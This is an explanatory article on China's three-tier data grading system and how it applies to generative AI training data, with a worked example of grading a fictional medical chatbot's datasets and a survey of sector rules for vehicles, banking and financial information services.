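# China's data grading rules and their effect on training and deploying generative AI

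## The three data tiers and the rules on generative AI

China's data grading system is a set of laws, regulations and technical standards that sorts data into three tiers (core, important and general) according to the harm that would result if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused it. Holders of higher-tier data have stricter duties. The system is based on the Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) an urgent matter for regulators. Separate rules, in force since August 2023, govern the data that companies may use to train generative AI that they offer to the Chinese public. The two sets of rules only partly overlap, and both use the word "grade", sometimes with different meanings.

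### Why China grades data

The Data Security Law aims both to promote the use of data and to protect national security, and these aims are in tension. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Article 7 commits the state to the free flow of data and to an economy in which data is a key factor. Article 4 places the same data under the "overall national security concept", the doctrine by which the Communist Party treats economic, technological and social affairs as security matters alongside military ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* reports that the government restated this doctrine in its 2024 regulation on network data. Grading serves both aims by letting officials concentrate controls on the data that would do the most damage in the wrong hands, while companies use and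 trade the rest.

Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires the state to grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that its alteration, destruction, leak or illegal use would do to national security, the public interest, or the rights of individuals and organisations. A national coordination mechanism, which the country's top security body set up under Article 5, guides the ministries as they compile catalogues of important data. Each region and department then draws up a catalogue for its own territory or industry. Legislators added core data only in the final version of the law, according to Inside Privacy's *China Enacts Data Security Law*, and did not specify the stricter controls that would apply to it.

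Chinese texts distinguish classification (分类), which sorts data by subject or sector, from grading (分级), which sorts it by potential harm. English translations tend to blur the two. A hospital's billing records and a power station's drawings belong to different classes, but they differ in grade only if leaking one could do more harm than leaking the other. Article 21 of the Data Security Law does not explain how to assess that harm. Companies had no national standard with definitions and a procedure until GB/T 43697-2024 was published in 2024.

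### Core, important and general data

Most of the system's practical duties apply to important data. The State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024) defines it as data in a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if tampered with, leaked or used illegally. One official example is vehicle flows around military zones, defence contractors and government offices at county level and above. It appears in the Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), which lists the data that companies in the city's free-trade zone need clearance to export. A foreign observer would learn very little from one car's trip past a barracks, but months of trips by thousands of connected cars may reveal when units move, which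 is presumably why the definition includes precision and scale.

Core data is the part of important data whose misuse could directly affect political security or other key national interests. The State Council left its handling to separate state provisions. *农业农村数据分类分级指南* (2026), the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs' draft guide to grading farm data, gives some idea of the threshold. Under the draft, harm on the scale of widespread crop failure in a single province is enough. A province-wide dataset on farmland or seed would be core data if it were detailed enough for a saboteur to cause such harm.

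General data is everything else, such as a shop's stock list. Under the ministry's draft, it includes one farmer's home address or subsidy record, even if a leak would seriously harm that farmer, because the harm is limited to one person. Huld's *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data* explains that under the national standard, too, data that affects only an organisation or individual citizens generally does not count as important. Sectors may subdivide the general tier, and the ministry splits it in two.

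State secrets fall outside all three tiers and come under a separate law. Sector guides tend to exclude military data too, as does the financial guide described in The News International's *China issues new financial data rules in major cybersecurity push* (2026).

A company that handles important data must put a named person and a management body in charge of its security. Under the State Council's regulation, it must also assess the risks every year and report to regulators at provincial level or above. It must carry out a further assessment before giving the data to another company, such as an AI developer, or hiring one to process it. Sending the data abroad requires a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator. Penalties also rise with the tier. In DigiChina's text of the law, neglecting the ordinary security duties brings a fine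 of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or up to 2 million in serious cases, while breaking the core-data rules in a way that endangers national interests brings a fine of 2 million to 10 million.

Companies first declare what they believe to be important data, and the regulator for their region or sector confirms it by notifying them or publishing the decision. Until then, even data that fits the definition does not need an export assessment, which is one of the tier's main requirements.

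### Three ways of sorting the same training data

The tiers mainly concern harm to the country and the public. Two other schemes, which address different concerns, apply to the same training data.

Personal information is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Latham & Watkins' *China Clarifies Privacy and Data Security Requirements* matches the Data Security Law to important data, the Personal Information Protection Law to personal information, and the older Cybersecurity Law to networks and critical infrastructure. The 2024 regulation covers all three areas. Sensitive personal information includes health records, biometric data, religious belief, financial accounts and a person's movements. A company that relies on consent to process it needs a separate, specific consent.

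The other scheme controls content. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) bar services from producing content that Chinese law prohibits, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Technical standards extend this control to training data by limiting its share of "illegal and unhealthy information". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a draft of one such standard under the title *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and its translators note that the draft's concept of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", so either word in an English title may refer to physical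 danger, hacking or politics.

The schemes can classify the same item quite differently. An essay attacking one-party rule would ordinarily be general data and may contain no personal information, yet a developer has to keep it out of the training data. A single patient's record is sensitive personal information but in most cases general data. Street video from a test car, with faces and number plates that the company has not yet processed as state rules require, is personal information and is on Beijing's list of important data, though content reviewers would have no reason to object to it.

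The schemes overlap at one volume threshold. A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people must follow some of the rules for handlers of important data, chiefly those on appointing a responsible person and on what happens to the data in a merger or bankruptcy, but the information does not become important data. A large chatbot operator could cross that threshold through its user accounts alone.

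The word "grade" can also cause confusion. In Articles 3 and 16 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, grading means supervising AI services by type and risk. Only Article 6 concerns graded data, and it encourages agencies to open public data, by type and grade, for use in training. A draft standard that appeared in July 2026, described in China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), grades AI applications by security risk. An application's grade under that draft is separate from the tier of the data it contains.

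### Who makes the rules, and how far they bind

The CAC coordinates network data security across the government and runs the filing systems that public AI services go through before launch. Regulators for finance, industry, transport, health and other fields supervise data in their own sectors and write guides for grading it. Data handlers follow these guides, and the general principle, according to LexBlog, is that each handler grades its own data. In June 2026, for example, six bodies including the CAC and the central bank issued a grading guide for financial information services. CQNews' *《金融信息服务数据分类分级指南》印发* (2026) reproduces their notice.

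Regional governments also help identify important data. Under the Shanghai municipal government's *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, the city's internet office, data bureau and industry regulators have companies grade their data. The agencies then compile a catalogue of important data from the results and file it with the office of the national coordination mechanism.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the technical documents. Its first guide to grading network data, *网络安全标准实践指南—网络数据分类分级指引* (2021), lists Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance among its technical supporters. All three now train large AI models.

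The National Data Administration (NDA), by contrast, is responsible for expanding the supply and use of data. On 26 November 2026 it published draft opinions with twelve measures on data rules for AI, according to 高's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). According to Yicai's *国家数据局征求意见 推动完善数据规则以赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026), the NDA would support training on data that companies collect or generate, and on derived data, meaning data produced by processing other data. A month earlier the state had inaugurated China National Data Group, a company meant to speed up the use of data and support AI, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

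The national legislature passes laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue departmental rules. All three are binding and rank in that order. The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, issued by the CAC and six other departments. National standards labeled GB are mandatory, while those labeled GB/T are only recommended. GB/T 43697-2024 is one of the recommended standards, so a company does not break the law merely by grading its data another way.

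In practice, recommended standards carry more weight than their name suggests. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) observes that regulators refer to the AI standards when they interpret and enforce the binding rules. Ministries also copy from recommended standards. The agriculture ministry's draft, for example, takes its definitions clause by clause from GB/T 43697-2024. The State Council wrote that standard's definition of important data almost word for word into a binding regulation. The "political security" test for core data, however, comes from the recommended standard, while the law itself has a looser list of national interests.

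| Date | Instrument | Force | Bearing on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | Data Security Law | Law | Creates the tiers and the catalogues |
| Nov 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Law | Consent and other legal grounds for personal information |
| Dec 2021 | TC260 guide to grading network data | Guidance | First method for grading |
| Aug 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Departmental rule | Lawful sources, consent and data quality for public services |
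| March 2024 | TC260-003, basic security requirements for generative AI | Committee document | Detailed tests for training data |
| Oct 2024 | GB/T 43697-2024 (issued in March) | Recommended standard | National definitions and grading procedure |
| Jan 2025 | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Administrative regulation | Duties for important data; one article on AI training data |
| April 2025 | Standard on pre-training and fine-tuning data, final version | Recommended standard | Security rules for both stages of training |
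| 2025 | Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law | Law | New Article 20 on AI |
| June 2026 | Grading guide for financial information services | Guidance from six regulators | Identification of important data in one sector |
| July 2026 | Standard on grading AI applications | Draft | Grades applications, not data |
| Nov 2026 | NDA opinions on data rules for AI | Draft | Wider use of data for training |

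### From collected data to a public service

A developer first gathers and cleans data from sources such as web pages, books, licensed collections or an institution's own files. Pre-training on a very large amount of this data gives a model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning on a smaller, selected set then adapts the model to a task such as answering patients' questions. Finally, the developer or a customer deploys the model, and users type in new data.

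The tiers apply at every stage, since the Data Security Law covers the collection, storage, use, processing and transfer of data by any organisation. Personal information rules apply when the developer collects and trains on the data, and again when users enter prompts. Content controls apply when the developer selects training data and when the model generates answers. The Interim Measures cover only services to the public, so they do not apply to a bank that trains a model for its own staff. The bank must still protect any important data it trains on.

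The rules on generative AI refer to the data tiers only indirectly. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires developers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and improve the quality of their data. It does not mention core or important data, and includes only a general reminder to comply with the Data Security Law and other laws. The State Council's one article on generative AI is no more specific. It requires providers to strengthen the security management of training data. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes the amended Cybersecurity Law as the statutory foundation for AI governance, but the training data obligation it then describes is again lawful sourcing.

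### What could show an effect

The legal texts thus leave open whether the tiers change what developers train on and how they deploy the resulting models, but the definitions suggest which developers are more likely to be affected. Many of the examples of important data in GB/T 43697-2024 are unpublished, such as undisclosed data on land and airspace, the design drawings of nuclear plants, and information on reserves of strategic materials. A developer who pre-trains a general model on public web text may seldom handle such data, while one who fine-tunes a model on a grid operator's or carmaker's records is much more likely to.

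That expectation may not hold, for two reasons. The standard requires companies to consider the effect of combining data as well as the grade of each item, so a large enough collection could be graded higher than any item in it. Linklaters' *China*, a briefing on the standard, also notes that an annex now counts data that may affect the security of AI as important data, though it is unclear whether that covers any training sets.

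Direct evidence would be a penalty, filing document or company statement that ties a decision about training data to the data's grade. Other evidence is easier to gather but also easier to misread. Researchers can test a Chinese chatbot and find that it will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but such a refusal points to content control and would occur without the tiers. Surveys can show that institutions withhold data from AI developers, but the institutions may have commercial motives they prefer not to mention. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could be following a grading rule or protecting its patients' sensitive personal information, and an outsider could not tell which.

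## How a dataset is graded under the national standard

GB/T 43697-2024 took effect on 1 October 2024. Shan Boshen and Zuo Xiaodong, who helped to draft it, describe it in a 2024 commentary as the basis for China's systems of data export control, security review and data trading. A company that follows the standard classifies its data by sector and business, describes the data with eight grading elements, estimates whom or what a misuse would harm and how badly, and then looks up the tier in a table. The first and last steps are nearly mechanical, but describing the data and estimating the harm take judgement, so two careful people can reach different tiers for the same file.

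A fictional developer can serve as a test case. The company is building a medical assistant, a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and it has three sources of training data:

- a crawl of public Chinese web pages, for pre-training;
- 1.5 million outpatient records of 600,000 patients, for fine-tuning, from twelve public hospitals in Guangdong province, which removed names and identity numbers but left the year of birth, home district, visit dates, diagnoses and prescriptions;
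- chats that 60,000 people typed into a closed trial version, also for fine-tuning.

### Sorting by sector and business

The company starts with an inventory of its data and notes the sector each item belongs to, such as finance, energy, transport, health or education. It then subdivides the data by a business attribute. Huld lists nine, including the department in charge, the stage of a process, the purpose and the source. Personal information needs a separate label at this point because other laws govern it.

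Classification determines whose rules the company then uses to measure harm. Where a sector regulator has issued grading rules, the company applies them and uses the national standard for anything they do not cover. A company that works in several sectors applies each sector's rules to that sector's data.

The web crawl belongs to no particular sector, so the national standard applies to it directly. The hospital records came from the health sector, but a software company now holds them. The agriculture ministry's draft has a sensible rule that data crossing sectors should, in principle, be graded as the sector of origin would grade it. By the same logic, the hospital records remain health data. The chats are harder to classify because people typed them into a software product but used them to describe their symptoms.

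### The eight grading elements

Next the company decides what to grade, which can be a single database field, a whole dataset, or data derived from other data. It then describes that object using eight elements, which the table shows for the hospital records.

| Element | What it describes | The hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Subject or line of business | Outpatient care |
| Group | People, organisations or things described | 600,000 patients |
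| Region | Area the data comes from | One province, broken down by district |
| Precision | Exactness of values, places and times | Exact visit dates, but no street addresses |
| Scale | Volume of data or number of things described | 1.5 million records |
| Depth | Hidden or detailed information that processing has brought out | Little, until someone links or analyses the records |
| Coverage | Share of the group or region included | About 0.5% of the province's residents |
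| Importance | Weight in the economy and society | Useful for tracking disease, hard to score |

Huld explains that domain, group, region and importance are usually qualitative, while precision, scale and coverage are numbers. Depth mainly matters for derived data.

Even measuring coverage requires judgment, because the analyst has to decide whether the relevant population is the province or the city. If all twelve hospitals served one city of 800,000 people, the same records would cover three quarters of its residents and give a foreign intelligence service, or an insurer, a fairly complete picture of that city's health.

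### From harm to tier

The analyst now considers what would be harmed if someone leaked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained, used or shared the data. The standard lists six things that could be harmed and three degrees of harm. KPMG (2024), in a briefing for the financial industry, combines the resulting tiers with an optional scheme that splits general data into four levels. The numbers in the matrix below are those levels, with 4 the highest. The matrix omits level 1, which is for data whose misuse would harm nobody.

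| Object of harm | Especially severe harm | Severe harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation | Core | Important | General (4) |
| Social order | Core | Important | General (4) |
| Public interest | Core | Important | General (4) |
| Rights of organisations or individuals | General (4) | General (3) | General (2) |

If a leak would harm several objects, the most serious harm determines the tier. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024) makes this one of its general principles.

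As the bottom row shows, very damaging data can still be general data. The analyst measures harm to organisations and individuals against the victim's own interests, but measures harm to the other four objects against the interests of the country, society or a whole industry. A leak that bankrupts a clinic is especially severe for the clinic but may barely affect the city's economy, so the clinic's accounts stay in the general tier.

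The top row has no general tier, so once an analyst decides that misuse would directly harm national security, even to the lowest degree, the data is graded at least important. Annex E of the standard has a long list of what counts as national security. As translated by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, it includes food and energy supply, the environment, scientific competitiveness, ideology and "socialist core values". An analyst who wanted to place a dataset in a higher tier could usually find an entry to justify it.

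The difference between important and core data is small on this row. In the agriculture ministry's draft, which adapts the standard's examples, general harm to national security means a threat to one of the listed fields, and severe harm means a serious threat. The draft is more concrete about the public interest, where especially severe harm could mean that at least 10 million people lose access to public facilities, open data or public services.

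No formula determines a dataset's degree of harm. *数据分类分级实践指南 2.0* (2024), a practical guide by the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists this among the main difficulties of grading. It adds that staff differ in experience and may label data as harmless by mistake or on purpose. The guide describes a mixture of software and human checking as the most accurate method, though slow and expensive, and reports that fully automatic tools have become the mainstream choice in China. Such tools work well on fields with a known format, like identity numbers, but are probably much weaker at detecting that a million individually harmless rows would together show how a disease is spreading.

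### Annex G and the identification of important data

Annex G of the standard is a guide to the boundary that matters most in practice, the one between general and important data. TC260 began work on it in 2021 as a separate standard. According to CISTEC, the committee circulated three drafts in 2022 but never approved any of them, and the guide became an annex instead. The other nine annexes are for reference, but Annex G is "normative", which means that anyone who claims to follow the standard has to follow it.

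Annex G starts from the matrix. Data has to meet one of the conditions for important data in the main text, and the analyst then considers a list of eighteen factors, from *a* to *r*. Any one of them is enough. Besides the military, nuclear and resource data that make up much of the list, several factors could affect AI developers:

- Factor *d* covers data that reflects the country's language, history, customs and values, such as records of cultural heritage.
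- Factor *f* covers data on major scientific achievements and on products under export control, including source code and key parameters.
- Factor *h* covers undisclosed software vulnerabilities and methods of cyberattack.
- Factor *p* covers the health of a national or regional population, and data on the treatment of large numbers of people.
- Factor *q* is a catch-all for other security interests, and artificial intelligence is among them.

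Without its opening condition about harm, factor *d* would make any large collection of Chinese text important data, since all of it reflects the language. Because of that condition, a company cannot determine a grade just by matching its data to an entry in the list.

Data that affects only one organisation or individual citizens is generally not important data, but there are exceptions. Factor *o*, for example, includes the trade secrets of key enterprises where they bear on the wider economy or an industry's competitiveness. A note to the matrix adds that large-scale harm to the rights of individuals or organisations may also harm social order, the public interest or national security. One patient's record is general data, but a large enough collection of patient records becomes important data, and the standard does not set the number at which this happens.

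### Grading the medical assistant's data

The web crawl is general data because anyone can already read the pages, so a leak would reveal almost nothing. Many of the examples in Annex G are limited to unpublished data, which supports this grade. The crawl's size does not change the grade, because a trillion words of public text do no more harm when stolen than they do on the web.

A crawler may collect data that was never meant to be public, such as a leaked list of a defence company's clients, and that data keeps whatever grade it had. A developer may also derive information that the pages don't state. For example, it could use every hospital's drug purchases, taken from public procurement notices, to map which districts are short of antiviral drugs. The map has a depth that the notices lacked, and factor *p* could apply to it.

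A political essay in the crawl would normally stay in the general tier too. An official could try to argue otherwise because Annex E lists ideological security, but the procedure measures harm from a leak or misuse of data, and an essay on the open web is already public.

**The hospital records are probably important data**, though the grade is arguable under the matrix alone. Harm to patients by itself leads only to the general tier, so the grade depends on whether a leak would cause severe or general harm to the public interest. The records cover only about 0.5% of the province and lack names, which supports the lower tier. Factor *p* and the detail in the records support the higher one, since diagnoses by date and district show where an infection started and how it spread.

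In May 2024, the Guangdong Health Economics Society issued a voluntary standard, *健康医疗信息 重要数据识别和管理指南*, drafted mostly by hospitals and security companies. It applies the national matrix and adds numerical thresholds. Handlers should in principle propose data as important if it contains the sensitive personal information of 100,000 people or more. They should also manage collections of more than a million outpatient records as important data if the records belong to the top level of an earlier provincial scheme. A sample catalogue entry in the guide lists a Dongguan hospital's 1,048,000 outpatient records as "important".

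The medical assistant's records exceed both figures, but the developer could still dispute the result. The guide's threshold of 100,000 people applies to personal information, which excludes anonymised data. A determined person could identify many of the patients from a birth year, a district and a series of exact dates, so the records are probably not anonymised. If they were, neither the threshold nor most privacy duties would apply. Factor *p* would still apply, because it concerns the health of a population and does not depend on anyone's identity. A developer that has anonymised its data may therefore wrongly assume that it has also lowered the data's grade.

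If the twelve hospitals contributed equally, each supplied the records of 50,000 patients, half the threshold. Each extract alone could be general data, and the collection becomes important data only when the developer combines the extracts. The standard's rule on combined data covers this case. No single hospital can see the combined set, so the developer has the duty to notice that the grade has changed.

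These outpatient records are very unlikely to be graded as core data. That grade requires especially severe harm to the public interest or severe harm to national security, and a leak on this scale would hardly cause either.

**The user chats are general data for now, at the highest level of that tier.** Many contain sensitive personal information, which Annex H, the reference for subdividing general data, puts at no lower than level 4 in a four-level scheme. The trial has 60,000 users, which is below Guangdong's threshold. If the assistant goes public and passes 100,000 users who discuss their health, the developer would in principle have to propose the chats as important data, assuming it accepts that a hospital guide applies to a chatbot. The increase in users would be the only reason for the change, since the messages would be no more revealing than before.

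### Derived data and trained models

Developers usually process data before training on it, so the grade of the processed data matters as much as the grade of the source. The standard defines derived data as the product of statistics, linking, mining, aggregation, de-identification and other processing. Annex I starts from the source data's grade and adjusts it for the effects of the processing. Masked data may be graded lower than its source, statistics that reveal the characteristics or movements of large groups should be graded higher, and data fused from several sources can be graded higher or lower.

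Annex J lists events that call for regrading a dataset, including a change in scale, a merger of datasets, the removal of key fields, anonymisation, a security incident and an instruction from a regulator. The list also includes a marked change in how the company uses or processes the data, even if the content stays the same. Hospitals that collected records for treatment and billing would therefore have reason to regrade them before handing them over for AI training.

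Under these annexes, a cleaned corpus fairly clearly keeps its grade. Removing duplicate pages and web formatting from the crawl, or correcting spelling in the hospital records, leaves in place the information that could do harm. Deleting visit dates and districts, however, makes the data less precise and outbreaks harder to trace, so the developer could argue for a lower tier. If the developer mixed the hospital records into the crawl, the combined corpus would take the higher grade, and the developer would have to guard terabytes of public web pages as important data, so it has good reason to store the two separately.

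An **embedding** is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage so that software can search for similar ones. The medical assistant might use embeddings of the hospital records to find comparable cases. The standard does not mention embeddings, but they fit its definition of derived data. Each one still corresponds to a single record, and an attacker can often recover much of a passage's wording from its embedding. The safe course is to give embeddings the same grade as the records.

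**Trained models** are the hardest case, because the standard doesn't mention model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Weights could arguably count as derived data, since the standard defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, and training is a kind of statistical processing. The Guangdong guide goes further than the national text by counting the results of mining or exploiting health data in bulk as important data. Read literally, that includes a model fine-tuned on 1.5 million records.

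The argument against automatically giving model weights the same grade as their training data rests on the word "directly" in the definition of important data. Someone who steals the weights does not directly obtain the training records. The thief would have to make the model reproduce them, and a well-trained model may reproduce few or none. On this view, the grade of the weights should depend on what an attacker can extract, which the developer can test by attempting the extraction. This fits the logic of grading by harm better than automatically copying the grade does, but the standard contains no such test, and a cautious regulator could reject the result.

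Weights could also be important data even if the model was trained entirely on public text. Factor *f*, which covers source code and key parameters, might apply if officials regarded the model as a major scientific achievement or restricted its export.

### The duties that follow

Under the State Council's regulation on network data, in force since 1 January 2025, most of the duties begin only once the authorities have confirmed the developer's declaration that the hospital records are important data.

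The developer then appoints its security officer and management body. Under Article 30, the officer must be a member of senior management with professional knowledge of data security, and may report directly to the authorities. The management body writes the security rules and emergency plans, monitors risks, runs drills and training, and handles complaints. If the company handles important data of a type and quantity specified by regulators, it must also check the backgrounds of the officer and other key staff.

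The yearly risk report covers the purpose, type, amount and location of the important data, the protective measures and how well they work, and any incidents. For the medical assistant, the use of hospital records for training would be reported to officials every year. The Guangdong guide recommends an assessment every six months, and another before a company publishes important data or gives it to anyone else. If the weights count as important data, that would include an assessment before releasing them for free download.

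Before it shares the records, processes them jointly with a partner, or hires a contractor to label diagnoses, the developer must consider whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how likely a leak is, whether the recipient is trustworthy, and whether the contract is strong enough to bind the recipient. It must then supervise the recipient and keep records of the transfer for at least three years. The contract and record-keeping rules also cover personal information, so they would apply to the hospital records even if the regulator classified those records as general data.

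If the developer's merger, split, dissolution or bankruptcy could endanger the records, it must report its plan for them and the recipient's name to provincial or higher authorities.

User chats could also trigger the duties on the security officer, the management body and mergers if they take a company past the threshold of 10 million people described earlier. A company whose medical assistant has 11 million users would thus need a senior security officer even if the regulator had classed none of its chats as important data. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a company to assess important data every year or before sharing it.

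## Sector rules for finance, industry, vehicles, health and other fields

The Data Security Law leaves it to each ministry to name the important data in its own field. Since the law took effect in 2021, the ministries have mostly explained how to grade data and have named little of the important data. In a 2025 study of data supply, Lin claimed that only the vehicle sector had defined important data. Here, a definition is usable if a developer can tell from it a file's likely grade without asking the regulator.

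### Vehicles

The CAC and four ministries issued trial provisions on vehicle data in August 2021, and they came into force that October. The provisions have no tiers, only a single class of important data with a concrete list:

- location data and flows of people and vehicles around military zones, defence contractors, and party and government offices at county level and above;
- traffic and logistics data that reflect how the economy is doing;
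- operating data from charging networks;
- video and images from outside the car that contain faces or number plates;
- personal information about more than 100,000 people.

The last entry covers any other data that regulators designate. The personal information entry has a lower threshold than the 10 million people the State Council later set, and a carmaker reaches it with a fairly small fleet.

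Developers of automated driving want street video most, and the provisions offer a way to use it. Carmakers should process data inside the vehicle where they can. If they send out footage of passers-by who could not give consent, they have to anonymise it, for example by blurring faces. Blurred footage no longer matches the entry on faces and plates, although a clip filmed along a barracks wall still matches the first entry. The provisions do not forbid training on important data, but a company that holds it must assess the risks, store the data in China and report to the provincial authorities by 15 December each year.

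Export lists have since added detail. The Beijing Municipal Government's 2025 edition, posted in May 2026, has ten kinds of important vehicle data. One covers remote control of a car (starting, unlocking and charging it) and the certificates a car uses for online updates. It also covers vehicle positions that a company has already shifted, as Chinese mapping law requires. The 2024 version of this entry included the working state of a car's electronic control units, which the 2025 entry omits. Another kind covers unpublished major vulnerabilities in connected cars, and a third covers supply-chain data that shows who makes the key parts and how those suppliers are doing. The tenth kind refers to other documents, including the 2026 edition of a national guide to exporting vehicle data.

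Beijing's list legally binds only companies that export data from the city's free-trade zone. But it describes the same legal category that the domestic duties apply to, so a carmaker in another province could reasonably use it to infer what regulators think the category covers.

### Five levels, then three

Financial regulators have written more about grading than anyone else, partly because several of them supervise the same institutions. The central bank, the People's Bank of China, issued the recommended five-level standard JR/T 0197-2020 a year before the Data Security Law took effect. Level 1 data can be public, and Levels 2 to 4 rise mainly with the harm a compromise would do to customers and firms. Level 5 covers data whose compromise would affect national security or seriously harm the public, and it includes important data. Securities firms had a separate four-level scheme from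 2018.

Many institutions had therefore already graded their data by number before the law introduced tiers with different names. Roughly, level 5 now covers both important and core data, while levels 1 to 4 cover general data. A bank relying on its old labels would know which files to guard most closely, but not whether a level 5 file was important or core.

### Banks and insurers

The National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, issued its data security measures on 27 December 2024 with immediate effect. Zheng, Yan and colleagues found that the final text differed only in minor ways from two earlier drafts, dated September 2023 and March 2024. The measures use the three national tiers and, according to the regulator's announcement, split general data into "sensitive data" and other general data. This "sensitive data" grade can include a corporate client's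 accounts, so it is wider than the legal category of sensitive personal information.

The regulator draws up the catalogue of important data for the sector, and each institution reports its own list. Quan, Li and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun point out in *银保数安新篇章* (2024) that institutions have an incentive to identify as little important data as possible, because the regulator has no duty to confirm or reject their lists. Huo Li wrote in the *Securities Times* in June 2026 that many banks, especially smaller ones, grade data crudely, use inconsistent criteria and scatter the work among departments.

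Suppose a bank wants to fine-tune a customer-service model on the transactions of two million customers. It would almost certainly have to treat the records as sensitive data at least. Quan, Li and colleagues list what follows from that grade:

- a security assessment before the work begins;
- authorisation or consent before the records go to anyone outside, even where they contain no personal information;
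- advance notice to the regulator when processing covers sensitive data in bulk;
- internal admission rules for the models and AI that the bank uses.

The grade also affects how a leak is classified. Under the annex on data security incidents, any leak of core data falls into the most serious class, while a leak of sensitive data is classified by the damage it causes. Institutions have two hours to make a first informal report and 24 hours to make a written one. If the bank's model output customers' records to a stranger, the bank would presumably have to classify the leak by the grade of those records.

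The sector's most direct rule on training data came in June 2026, when the same regulator issued guiding opinions on AI in banking and insurance. Under Point 24, institutions are to apply graded data protection to AI, improve their data-masking rules, and avoid data that directly identifies individuals. The point also bars the use of names, identity numbers, phone numbers, bank card numbers "and other" personal and private information to train or optimise generative models.

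How far the ban reaches depends on those last words. On a broad reading, no data about an identifiable customer can go into a generative model, even with the customer's consent. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only direct identifiers, and a bank may train on transaction data once it removes them. The instruction to mask data supports the narrow reading, since masking would have little point if the whole record were off limits. On either reading, the ban depends on whether data identifies a person, not on its grade. It could therefore stop a bank from training on general data that identifies customers but not on important data such as regional cash flows.

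To support training, the regulator also wants institutions to build high-quality datasets by cleaning, labelling and synthesising data, and to share them lawfully with one another. They should keep training records for at least as long as the business using the model continues. Models brought in from outside must have passed the CAC's filing. China Daily (2026) reports that an official of the regulator described the aim as controlling AI risks while promoting digital finance.

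### The central bank's measures

The central bank issued its own data security measures on 9 May 2025 and gave institutions until 30 June to comply. *Key Implications of PBoC Data Measures and Actions* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2025) calls them the central bank's first comprehensive regulation on the subject. They apply by type of business rather than type of institution. They cover monetary credit and macroprudential supervision (Linklaters, *Navigating the central bank's new data security measures*, 2025), as well as payments, credit reporting and anti-money-laundering work. A bank's payment records can therefore come under both regulators.

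The tiers are again core, important and general, and the central bank compiles the catalogue. *Understanding the PBOC’s New Data Security Management Measures*, an article-by-article summary by Data Thinking Notes, describes two further gradings, sensitivity and availability. Sensitivity rises with the harm that a leak or misuse would cause to people, organisations or the public. Availability rises with the disruption that tampering or loss would cause, and determines how much recent data a system must be able to recover. A list of exchange rates that a bank needs every second could score low on sensitivity and high on availability.

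Under the articles on data handling, anyone who uses data in development or testing needs internal approval and must de-identify the data unless the development environment has the same security controls as the live one. If items of different sensitivity are processed together and separate protection is impractical, the strictest measures apply to all of them. Institutions must also assess the risks of their algorithms, including whether they can explain the results, and prepare a fallback for automated decisions. The summary by Data Thinking Notes lists no article on generative AI, but fine-tuning seems to count as development. If so, a bank could either de-identify its payment records or secure its training cluster to the standard of its production systems. The June 2026 ban on identifiers limits the second option for generative models.

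### Financial information services

The third financial text, from the CAC, covers companies that supply market data, analysis and news to investors. Linklaters' *New guidance on classifying data and identifying important data* (2026) includes financial technology firms and rating agencies in this group, along with 31 foreign providers registered with the CAC. A draft appeared in January 2026. The industry association ASIFMA sent the CAC its members' suggestions in February (*Draft Guidelines on Data Classification and Grading for Financial Information Services*, 2026), and six government bodies published the final guide in June.

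The guide has four tiers: core, important, sensitive general and ordinary general. Its matrix follows the national standard, but data that could do slight harm to the economy, social order or the public interest goes into the sensitive general tier, along with data that could do severe harm to a person or firm. It sorts everything a provider holds into 67 types and gives a lowest reference grade for each, which makes it a good deal easier to use than the national standard. For data about users, the reference grades are numbers:

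| Data about users | Important data from | Core data from (January draft only) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information on individuals | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Transactions of individuals | 1 million people | 100 million people |
| Biometric data | 100,000 people | 10 million people |
| Basic information on organisations | 1 million organisations | 10 million organisations |
| Transactions of organisations | 100,000 organisations | 10 million organisations |

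Duan, Quan and colleagues at Han Kun regard the removal of the core thresholds as the most notable change from the draft (*从原则到细则*, 2026). Under the draft, a market-data app with 100 million users would have held core data because of its user count alone. Now its user data starts as important data and becomes core only if the company or a regulator concludes that a leak would do more serious harm.

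The draft's annexes, which Global Law Office reproduces, count behavioural data and user profiles as basic information. Questions people type into a financial chatbot probably fit that description. If so, a finance assistant with 10 million users would hold important data, whereas a general chatbot of the same size would not under the State Council's regulation.

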